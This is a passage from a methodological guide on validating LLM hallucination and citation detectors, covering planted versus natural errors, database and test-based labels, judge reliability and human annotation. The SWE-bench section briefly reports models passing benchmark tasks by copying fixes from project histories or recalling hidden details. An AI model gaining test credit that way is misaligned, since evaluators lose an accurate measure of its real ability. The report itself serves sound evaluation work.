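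The claim about RAGTruth does not match the paper's own table, in which one method scores 0.78, another scores 0.39, and a third has no score because it does not apply. Most of the others score near chance. But Chen and colleagues report 0.871 for their fine-tuned model and 0.825 for the LLM judge on RAGTruth's question-answering part, so some methods can detect its errors. ReDeEP, a detector that reads internal states, also did better than chance, reaching 0.747 and 0.798 when it used the same Llama-2 models that had written the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote none of RAGTruth's labelled answers. Its internal states while reading another model's text may contain little trace of that model's mistakes.

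### How a planted benchmark came to pass for a natural one

HaluBench has a special place in the argument of *PARALLAX*, because two detectors, SAPLMA and the paper's own DRIFT, scored 0.91 on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers labelled by an LLM judge, and conclude that these detectors pick up real signs of hallucination. Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, describe something quite different:

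| Source | Items | Origin of the faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT, told to write a false answer |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o, told to alter a correct answer |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Errors that models made unprompted |

About two-thirds of HaluBench therefore comes from HaluEval, the dataset that *PARALLAX* treats as the most contaminated. Only about 6% comes from a source with natural errors, so the score of 0.91 is weak evidence of performance on such errors. The overlap would also help explain why DRIFT, when trained on one dataset and tested on another, did best going from HaluEval to HaluBench. Much of this may be transfer between two samples of the same benchmark, though the paper presents it as transfer between similar kinds of benchmark.

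*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) makes the same mistake, describing HaluBench as about 15,000 "real world LLM prompt and response examples". The confusion is understandable, because Ravi and colleagues stress that their samples come from real-world domains such as finance and medicine. The documents and questions do come from those domains, but almost none of the errors occurred there. To tell whether a benchmark's errors are natural, a reader needs to know who wrote the faulty answers and what instructions the writer had.

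One experiment in *PARALLAX* comes closer to a fair comparison. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a model answer HaluEval's questions freely and ran DRIFT on the new answers. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Because the questions were the same, differences in topic or passage length could not explain the drop. But the new answers needed new labels, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not say where these came from. If a program labeled the answers by comparing them with short references, for instance, wrong labels alone could have lowered the score.

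### Claims that planted errors can support

When a detector misses planted errors, that is good evidence of a blind spot. Suppose the institute inserts 100 invented papers credited to real researchers in real journals, checks that none of the papers exists, and finds that its detector fails to flag 60 of them. The detector cannot be relied on to catch that fault, however rare it is in practice. The institute does not need natural errors to reach this conclusion, and for rare but serious faults, planting errors may be the only test available.

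A high score supports a much narrower claim. If the detector catches 98 of the 100, the institute knows that it can catch invented papers of the sort the tester thought to write. The sensitivity to natural errors depends on which kinds occur and how well the detector catches each of them:

sensitivity = sum over all kinds of (share of natural errors of that kind × sensitivity to that kind)

A planted test can at best supply the second factor. Suppose the detector catches 98% of planted citations that are wholly invented but only 60% of those made by corrupting some details of a real reference. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its sensitivity is 79%. Among the fabricated citations that Ansari sorted, wholly invented ones outnumbered partly corrupted ones by 66 to 27. With that mix, the detector's sensitivity would be 87%. If the ratio were reversed, it would be 71%. Because the tester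 chose the mix of planted errors, the test cannot establish which figure applies to natural errors. All three figures also assume that natural errors of each kind are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which the results for Lynx and the fine-tuned model give reason to doubt.

Planted errors can't be used to estimate how often errors occur, because the tester decides how many to plant. Natural errors can also give a misleading rate if someone selected them. Besides its planted errors, HaluEval contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled. Li and colleagues chose the queries for these from a pool of 52,000, keeping the ones on which three ChatGPT responses differed most from one another. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses (19.5%), and the paper presents that figure as a sign of how often ChatGPT hallucinates. If the other 47,000 queries had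 produced no hallucinations, the rate across the whole pool would have been 1.9%, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere above that.

Such selection is common because it saves labelling effort. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that HaluEval 2.0, a later benchmark that also keeps the questions most likely to cause hallucinations, may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use. TRIVIA+ started from questions on which a commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of faulty answers to about 35%. These sets can still show how well a detector catches natural errors, as long as the selection did not favour errors that are unusually easy or hard to detect. Estimating how often errors occur requires a random sample of ordinary outputs.

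The institute could plant 100 errors of each kind it worries about and separately have people check a random sample of summaries from normal work. If one summary in ten is faulty, 200 summaries would yield about 20 natural errors. A detector that caught 15 of them would have an estimated sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. That is much less precise than a figure based on hundreds of planted errors, but it estimates the sensitivity the institute's readers depend on. The report should give the two results separately, because the more numerous planted errors would dominate an average.

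## Ground truth from execution, records and measurement

Testers can sometimes label natural errors without using a language model, by running a program against tests, looking up a citation in a database, or computing an answer from measured data. These checks don't inherit a model's mistakes, which removes the most direct cause of shared errors. They are also fast. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references, used a lookup tool to classify 375,440 model-written citations, far more than people could check by hand.

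But the result of a check is not the property that the tester wants to label:

| Check | What the tester observes | What she wants to know | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | It finishes without crashing | Whether its output is right | A program with a wrong formula can run without crashing |
| Running software tests | Every test passes | Whether the program does what the task asked | The tests cover too little or demand too much |
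| Looking up a citation | A database has a matching record | Whether the citation is sound | The paper exists but does not support the claim |
| Computing an answer from records | A number | The true value | Some of the records are wrong |

ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, measures separately whether a model's program runs and whether it completes the task. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one configuration in which Claude's programs ran on 92.2% of the tasks but completed only 32.4%. If a tester had labelled every program that ran as error-free, about two-thirds of those labels would have been wrong.

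### What a citation match establishes

A match in a publication database is good evidence that a paper exists, but not that it supports the claim, as with the real paper on pupils' weight cited for a claim about attendance. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked existence and support separately. Models with search tools answered open questions in biomedicine and gave 4,863 citations. Only 0.7% of the identifiers did not lead to a real paper. An LLM judge rated 15.9% of the remaining citations as not supporting the claim, and a judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. In one case, a model reported that a vaccine's efficacy against Covid-19 remained at about 91%, which was roughly correct, but the identifier it gave was for an eye study that does not mention a vaccine.

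If these rates hold for all the citations, an existence check would have caught about 34 bad ones and missed between 500 and 800. The second estimate is less certain because no database records whether a paper supports a given claim. Jeong had to rely on LLM judges to assess support and left a comparison with medical experts for future work.

A match does not even prove that the cited paper exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, though at least two real papers had cited it. The checker presented with *CiteAudit* is instructed to reject a reference if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so an invented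 paper could count as real once enough authors had copied the citation.

### What a missing match establishes

A missing match is much weaker evidence. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 computational linguistics papers and compared the titles of selected references with database records, using the formula

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other / length of the longer title)

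They treated a reference as suspect if no record reached a similarity of 0.9. A real paper can fail this test. In one of their examples, Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had cut off the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" after "natural". The full title has 86 characters and the short one 60, so their similarity is only 0.70. The same threshold would accept an invented title that replaced "large" with "small", since that takes at most five edits and leaves the similarity at 0.94 or higher.

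The search left 2,950 papers with at least one suspect reference. Sakai and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed a non-existent reference in only 295. Of the 2,256 papers with exactly one suspect reference, 123 (5.5%) contained a non-existent one, so a program that labelled every unmatched reference as non-existent would have been wrong about 19 times in 20 on those papers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the team gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Several suspect references in the same paper were better evidence. Of the 28 papers with four, 17 had a non-existent one.

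Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem with 111 million references. Their initial lookup failed for 4.9%. Excluding non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%, and they then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Instead of labelling every remaining reference as invented, they estimated how often the lookup had failed before LLMs were in wide use:

estimated share invented = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

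By August 2025, this method gave an estimate of 0.39% invented references for arXiv, a large collection of preprints. It assumes that the lookup would otherwise have kept failing at the same rate. It estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify them, so it can't supply labels for testing a detector. The check also relied partly on a language model, because Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide which unmatched references were non-academic. Any invented papers it excluded by mistake would have lowered their estimate.

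### How far to search before calling a paper invented

In an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then manually searched for all 636 works that the reviews cited. They used Google Scholar, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat, Amazon and publishers' websites, among other sources. As a final check on each apparently fabricated work, they browsed the relevant journal issue and searched the publisher's website. A work's absence from the issue is stronger evidence of fabrication than a failed database search, because a journal's own contents page should list everything in the issue.

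They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. They counted a citation as real if the work existed, even if some details were wrong, and 43% of GPT-3.5's real citations and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. Including those would raise the share of faulty citations to 74% and 38%. *CiteAudit* counts some of these errors, such as a wrong journal, but not wrong page numbers, so its rule would give figures in between. The choice of rule still matters for newer models. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 7% of 2,736 references were fabricated, but 51% had at least one error.

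Even careful searches leave some cases unsettled. For *CiteAudit*, at least two team members reviewed each citation, and the team dropped any it could not agree on. This keeps doubtful labels out of the benchmark, but it probably also removes references that are hard for detectors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference also contained demonstrably fabricated details.

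The institute could instead keep a third label, "unresolved", and report how much the unresolved cases could change the detector's precision. Suppose that 20 of the 900 summaries it had counted as clean cite a work that nobody can find or rule out, and that the detector flags 18 of them. If all 20 works are real, the detector's precision is 90 / 135, or 67%, as before. If all 20 are invented, it is 108 / 135, or 80%. The institute should report this range, because only further searching can narrow it.

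Test results also depend on the form in which real references appear. *CiteAudit* has a generated part, with real references taken from official bibliographic files, and a real-world part, with references as they appear in manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated part, but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the real-world part. GPTZero, a commercial checker, flagged 17% of the real references in the generated part and 47% in the real-world part. *CiteAudit* cites GPTZero's identical detection rate for fake references in the two parts (72.4%) as evidence that the generated part is realistic, but that comparison leaves out the real references. A tester who took real references only from official files would greatly overestimate the specificity of either tool.

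### Answers computed from measurements

Some answers, such as the median efficiency of solar cells made from a particular material, depend on hundreds of papers and can't be looked up, but a program can compute them from a database. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used computed answers to test LLM judges in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. Their 755 questions concern solar cells made from perovskites, a class of crystalline materials, and the answers come from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

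Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B answered each question, giving 4,530 answers. One system used no outside material, four retrieved passages from papers in different ways, and one could also query the device database in SQL. Fixed rules determined which answers were correct. For example, a median had to be within 5% of the computed value, and a count had to match exactly. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

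Three judges marked the answers under three conditions. These are their kappas against the computed labels:

| Judge | Computed answer and scoring rule | Retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

Retrieved passages barely helped Claude. The judges saw at most eight per question, too few to verify a median drawn from hundreds of papers. Without the computed answers, Claude's raw agreement was 84.9%, only 5.3 percentage points above the 79.6% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

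A plausible overall score could also hide many wrong verdicts. With the retrieved material, Claude marked 20.8% of the answers correct, close to the true 20.4%. But it rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. About a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

When the two Qwen judges saw only the questions and answers, both ranked the system with no outside material first, although its true accuracy of 4.2% was the lowest of the six. Han and colleagues call this an inverted leaderboard, but the rankings were closer to random than to a full reversal. The judges' Kendall's tau scores were 0.07 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the correct order, values near 0 indicate a random order, and −1 is the exact reverse.

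Without the computed answers, Claude accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers, and so estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4% when it was actually 52.6%. When Claude could see the database queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. It caught some of the mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean when the question asked for a median.

These results are good evidence that a judge cannot check a statistic about a whole literature by reading a few passages. The size of the drop in kappa is harder to interpret because judges in the best condition received the scoring rule along with the answer, and some questions are ambiguous without the rule. For example, a judge may not know whether a question about peak efficiency includes cells with several stacked light-absorbing layers. Giving judges the rule but not the answer would show how much of the drop is due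 to such ambiguity.

A kappa of 0.982 also does not show that the computed answers are correct. Claude had those answers in its prompt, so if one was wrong, the judge and the label would probably both have been wrong. Only the calculation is "mathematically absolute", the phrase Han and colleagues use for their ground truth. They found 13 records with suspiciously high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light, which are not comparable with measurements in standard sunlight. Six of the 755 computed answers depend on those records, but leaving out those six questions changed no kappa by more than 0.005 and did not affect the ranking results.

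Bad records would also tend to favour the SQL system, because it queries a device database like the one used to compute the answer key and can repeat the same errors. Outsiders can't look for more such cases because the questions, computed answers, generated answers and judges' verdicts are not public.

### How software tests mislabel solutions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes every test for that task. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made, and the model doesn't see them. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

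For these labels to be right, two things must hold:

- if a solution is correct, it passes, which requires that the tests demand nothing beyond the task description
- if a solution passes, it is correct, which requires that the tests cover everything the description asks for

OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and in 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit that still found many violations of the first condition. In a task from the project pylint, the developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a model that fixes the problem correctly can still fail because it chose another name.

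In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The task description covers one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. The results were:

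| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description does not specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| **Total** | **59.4%** |

The 59.4% rate can't be extended to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure. It found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit. Auditing often-failed tasks is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since those tests make a model appear to succeed.

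A test can accept a wrong solution. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the only test checks that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A program that also deletes repeated numbers, turning 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, will pass because the test contains no repeats.

OpenAI found this fault too when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement in February. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is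 broken.

The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the reviewers would have called an unflagged task broken.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are not known to be broken. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests did not catch. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the description.

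OpenAI found evidence of such memory in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a particular version of the software might have added it. Models can also find solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A copied fix may work, so it can be right to label the code "correct" even when passing the tests is no evidence that the model could have written it.

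Tests that reject correct solutions also lower the measured sensitivity of a tool that detects faulty code, even if the tool is perfect. Mislabelled clean summaries had the same effect on the citation detector. To find out how often the tests make each kind of mistake, engineers need to examine random samples of both passing and failing solutions.

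## People as the source of labels

Somebody usually has to read the text to judge whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, which a database can't show, or whether a summary misrepresents its source, which software tests can't show. People make many mistakes in these judgments, but often for different reasons than models. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared thousands of judgments by people and by GPT-4o on whether a cited passage supports a sentence, and examined cases where the two differed. Some people had read carelessly and overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o had confused police with security specialists, or ignored the last part of a sentence.

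Human labels are valuable for validating a detector mainly because human errors have different causes from the detector's. If a tired reader misses a line, there is no particular reason for an LLM-based detector to err on the same summary, so the errors are closer to independent.

Human labels can still contain the same errors as a model's. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some people marked a sentence as supported because they remembered the fact, even though the passage did not contain it. A model can make the same mistake. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and LLM judges may agree because similar biases affect both, so testers may need to check the human labels too.

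### A procedure for labelling

Raters need written criteria, including rules for awkward cases, before they start. *HalluClear* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, built its rules from specific cases. Its annotators can give an output more than one error type, joined by "and" if the errors occur in different places or by "or" if a single error fits either type. Without that distinction, one error that fits two types would look like two errors.

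A pilot helps find gaps in the rules and in the annotators' knowledge. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of errors in model-written summaries, began with a pilot of 30 summaries. Many required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked, and many source passages contradicted themselves. The team removed such passages before the main round.

An LLM judge may look better when it is tested against non-expert raters, who cost less than experts. When Bavaresco and colleagues compared models with human ratings on graded scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They suggest, while calling the explanation speculative, that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, whereas experts apply stricter criteria. The comparison also mixes different datasets and tasks. If they are right, a tester who hires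 cheaper raters brings back some of the shared errors that human labels were supposed to avoid.

Raters should not see the detector's verdict, which could influence their own. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness labels, the annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' predictions or the benchmarks' existing labels. The tester should also hide which model wrote each output, because a model's reputation can influence raters. Removing names and shuffling the outputs takes little work, but a familiar writing style can still reveal the model.

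At least two people should label each output separately, and the tester should measure their agreement before they discuss the labels. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled, and their kappa was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Agreement was lower on questions that invite common misconceptions (kappa 0.690) than on those that require combining several facts (0.832), a difference the overall figure does not show.

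How well people agree with each other also limits how much agreement a tester should expect from a judge. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single rater agrees with the combined label of all raters. Kappa was 0.74 on a dataset about the factual consistency of summaries, but only 0.27 on one about the safety of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o scored 0.72 on the first dataset, so it agreed with the combined label almost as well as a typical rater did.

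Disagreements then go to an adjudicator, or back to the raters for discussion. The annotators for *FaithBench* discussed theirs in a second round, in which the team encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident. First-round agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After the discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.748 for the clearly clean and clearly faulty categories. Discussion can correct oversights, but agreement after discussion does not show how reliably people apply the criterion on their own. A validation report should therefore give the first-round figure as well.

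The tester should publish every rater's original label alongside the final label. Other researchers can then recalculate the agreement between raters, combine the labels by a different rule, or check whether a detector fails mainly where the raters disagreed.

### Labels made by correcting a model's labels

The study by Thakur and colleagues suggests how the result may change when people correct a model's labels to save time. It used answers from 45 submissions to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. The judges compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support. On 22 topics they worked from scratch, and on 14 others they could see GPT-4o's label. Of the figures below the counts, the percentages of exact agreement are published and the rest are calculated from the published tables.

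| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "full support" | 66% | 76% |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "partial support" | 33% | 59% |
| Agreement when GPT-4o chose "no support" | 76% | 84% |

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, could explain the higher agreement. The biggest difference is in "partial support", the label for borderline cases. People still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was badly wrong. GPT-4o's label was "full support" and the person's was "no support" in 5.9% of the cases labeled from scratch and 6.3% of the edited ones.

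Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's label led people to reread a passage and find support they would otherwise have missed. The topics also differed, so some of the 16-point difference may be unrelated to editing. A better test would use the same sentences in both conditions and randomly assign which raters see the model's label.

Thakur and colleagues also had another person label 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On topics originally judged from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original judge 31% of the time. On the edited topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The result suggests that many of the original human labels were mistakes, but this depends on one person's judgment.

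The follow-up provides much less evidence about anchoring because it covered only disagreements between the rater and GPT-4o. When an anchored rater accepts a wrong label from GPT-4o, the two agree, so the follow-up missed the error.

Other evidence, including the Agudo experiment described earlier, suggests caution. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on LLM suggestions, but leaves open whether experts would do so less. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, therefore showed annotators the model's output only after they had labelled the texts themselves. The model still found several examples that people had missed.

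Labels that people edited from a model's draft are a particularly poor basis for validating that model, since they can share its errors. The institute could still use a model's output to find possible oversights, but should keep the labels that people gave before seeing it.

### When two labels are both reasonable

Some disagreements over labels are mistakes. In the TREC study, one answer stated that the singer Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited article quoted a source who called her "way less naive", but the published extract contained nothing about her being more discerning. The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label fits better because the instructions defined partial support as support for some of the information in the sentence.

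Rereading would not resolve other disagreements. Suppose a summary says that free meals "greatly" raised attendance, and the source reports an increase of three percentage points. One of the institute's raters calls this an exaggeration and another thinks it is fair. Both have understood the source, and the criterion sets no threshold for "greatly". Adjudication would produce a single label, but a detector that gave the other label would not clearly be wrong.

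In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases in which a rater could find more than one label reasonable. Testers usually require raters to pick one, which is called forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. If the options are "faulty" and "clean", a rater can select either label or both.

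Forced choice loses the difference between these groups:

share choosing "faulty" = share accepting only "faulty" + *s* × share accepting both

where *s* is the proportion of people accepting both who pick "faulty" when they have to choose. Suppose 60% of raters choose "faulty" for the sentence about attendance. Perhaps 60% accept only "faulty" and 40% accept only "clean". Or perhaps 20% accept only "faulty" and 80% accept both, with half of them picking each label. In the first case, 40% of raters think the sentence is definitely not faulty, and in the second nobody does, yet the recorded answers are identical.

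Forced-choice agreement can lead a tester to choose the wrong judge. Suppose all the raters find both labels reasonable for a certain kind of summary, and pick "clean" when forced to choose. Judge A also finds both reasonable but picks "faulty". Judge B considers only "clean" reasonable. Forced-choice agreement is 0% for A and 100% for B, even though A shares the raters' view. If the institute wants to hold back every summary that people could reasonably call faulty, A is the better judge.

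In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, standard validation with forced-choice ratings selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Standard validation doesn't always select a worse judge, and an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives examples of both outcomes. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, both methods ranked the same judge first. On a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error of that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

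These experiments partly simulated the human ratings. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues varied an assumed probability, β, that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of values for β from the judges, which had answered in both formats. The results therefore show how much the choice of judge can matter if people's uncertainty resembles that of models, but measuring the actual effect would require response sets from people.

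If "faulty" is the positive label, β also gives a way to correct forced-choice data:

share accepting "faulty" = share choosing "faulty" + β × share choosing "clean"

With 60% choosing "faulty" and a β of 0.3, the share accepting it is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 72%. If the institute held back any summary that at least 70% of raters would accept as faulty, the correction would change the decision. Guerdan and colleagues found that they could select judges almost as well with both kinds of rating for only 100 items as with complete information. But they first recommend avoiding the problem where possible, by telling raters how to resolve ambiguous cases or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

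### Cases on which detectors disagree

Bao and colleagues used human labels where automatic ones were most in doubt. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and selected source passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The final benchmark has 660 summaries. Annotators could label a passage in a summary "consistent", "unwanted" (a clear and unwelcome error), "questionable" (people might reasonably disagree about it) or "benign" (it added something that the source did not support but that readers would accept).

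All the detectors tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) near 50%, which is chance level. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest, 57.7%. These scores are partly a result of selecting summaries on which detectors disagreed. If three of five detectors call a summary faulty and two call it clean, then either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. But seven detectors not used in the selection also scored between 49% and 58%, although several of them were related to detectors that were.

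The scoring rule lowered the results further by counting benign additions as clean, even though the benchmark defines them as unfaithful to the source. Based on the published rates for each model, about 30% of the summaries in the "clean" group contained a benign addition. A detector that perfectly applied the strict faithfulness rule would flag all of these summaries, so its specificity would be about 70%.

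The results on *FaithBench* therefore describe performance on hard cases under a particular rule, and would poorly estimate accuracy in ordinary use. They also do not cover errors that all five detectors missed, because the selection favoured summaries on which the detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a later judge, FaithJudge, nevertheless reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on the benchmark using OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It also reports that some of the human labels in *FaithBench* are wrong, so even a perfect detector might not reach 100%.

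### The effect of discarding disputed cases

Unlike Bao and colleagues, many testers leave out the cases on which raters disagree. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, dropped the 14% of responses on which their annotators reached no clear verdict. The discarded cases, like the citations that the *CiteAudit* team dropped, are often hard for a detector.

Suppose the institute's raters disagree on 80 of the 1,000 summaries, and a longer search shows that 20 of these contain an invented citation and 60 are clean. The detector catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 24 of the 60. Leaving out all 80 changes its results as follows:

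| Summaries counted | Errors caught | Sensitivity | False alarms | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 45 of 900 | 95% | 67% |
| The 920 undisputed | 78 of 80 | 97.5% | 21 of 840 | 97.5% | 79% |

The detector's reported miss rate has fallen from 10% to 2.5%, although the detector hasn't changed. In ordinary use, it will still have to judge the kinds of summary the institute left out. If the detector had been equally accurate on disputed and undisputed summaries, discarding the disputed ones would not have changed its reported miss rate.

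Leaving out answers on which an LLM judge gives inconsistent verdicts can have a similar effect. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested its judge on 2,000 answers with human labels, but excluded 147 that the judge had first called hallucinated and then, on a second check, factual. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of the remaining 1,853. Its agreement on all 2,000 could be from 88% to 96%, depending on how many of the 147 it would have got right. The 95.3% figure is appropriate for the labels used in that study, because the same procedure discarded undecided cases there too, but it would mislead someone who needs a verdict on every answer.

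Testers can avoid the problem by reporting results with and without the disputed cases, and stating how many there were. For cases that nobody can settle, they can give a range, as with the unresolved citations.

### How many errors people need to label

Careful labelling is slow, so human-labelled sets are often small. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of real errors in the set, which may be much smaller than the number of outputs. The institute's detector caught 90 of 100 errors, but it might have caught 86 or 93 of another 100 errors of the same kind.

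A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. If the detector catches a share *p* of *n* errors, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 90 out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. The institute therefore can't claim that the detector catches at least 90% of invented citations, or that it is better than one with a true sensitivity of 85%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of errors grows:

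| Errors caught | Observed sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A detector that catches every error in a small set may still have a fairly high miss rate. If it catches 20 out of 20 errors, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 84% to 100%. The institute's estimate of specificity is more precise because it is based on 900 clean summaries. With 855 correct passes, the interval is about 93% to 96%.

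These intervals allow for chance in which errors ended up in the set, but not for wrong labels or a poorly chosen sample. They also assume that the errors are independent. If ten of the 100 invented citations come from summaries of the same confusing report, the detector may catch or miss them together, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Valjakka and colleagues allowed for this dependence in the interval for their kappa by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions and keeping the three models' answers to each question together. The institute could do the same by resampling whole source reports.

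## Tasks written by people and tasks written by models

Raters can only label the outputs they are given, and those outputs depend on what someone asked the model to do. If all of the institute's 1,000 requests had concerned topics with hundreds of well-known papers, the institute would have learned little about obscure topics, even if the raters had labeled every summary correctly. On obscure topics, the model has fewer real papers to recall and may invent more.

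Who wrote a task matters separately from where its label came from. People and models can also write a task together, as when a researcher picks a report and a model writes a question about it. A set of tasks written by people keeps models from shaping the tasks, but its labels can still be wrong.

### What each kind of author offers

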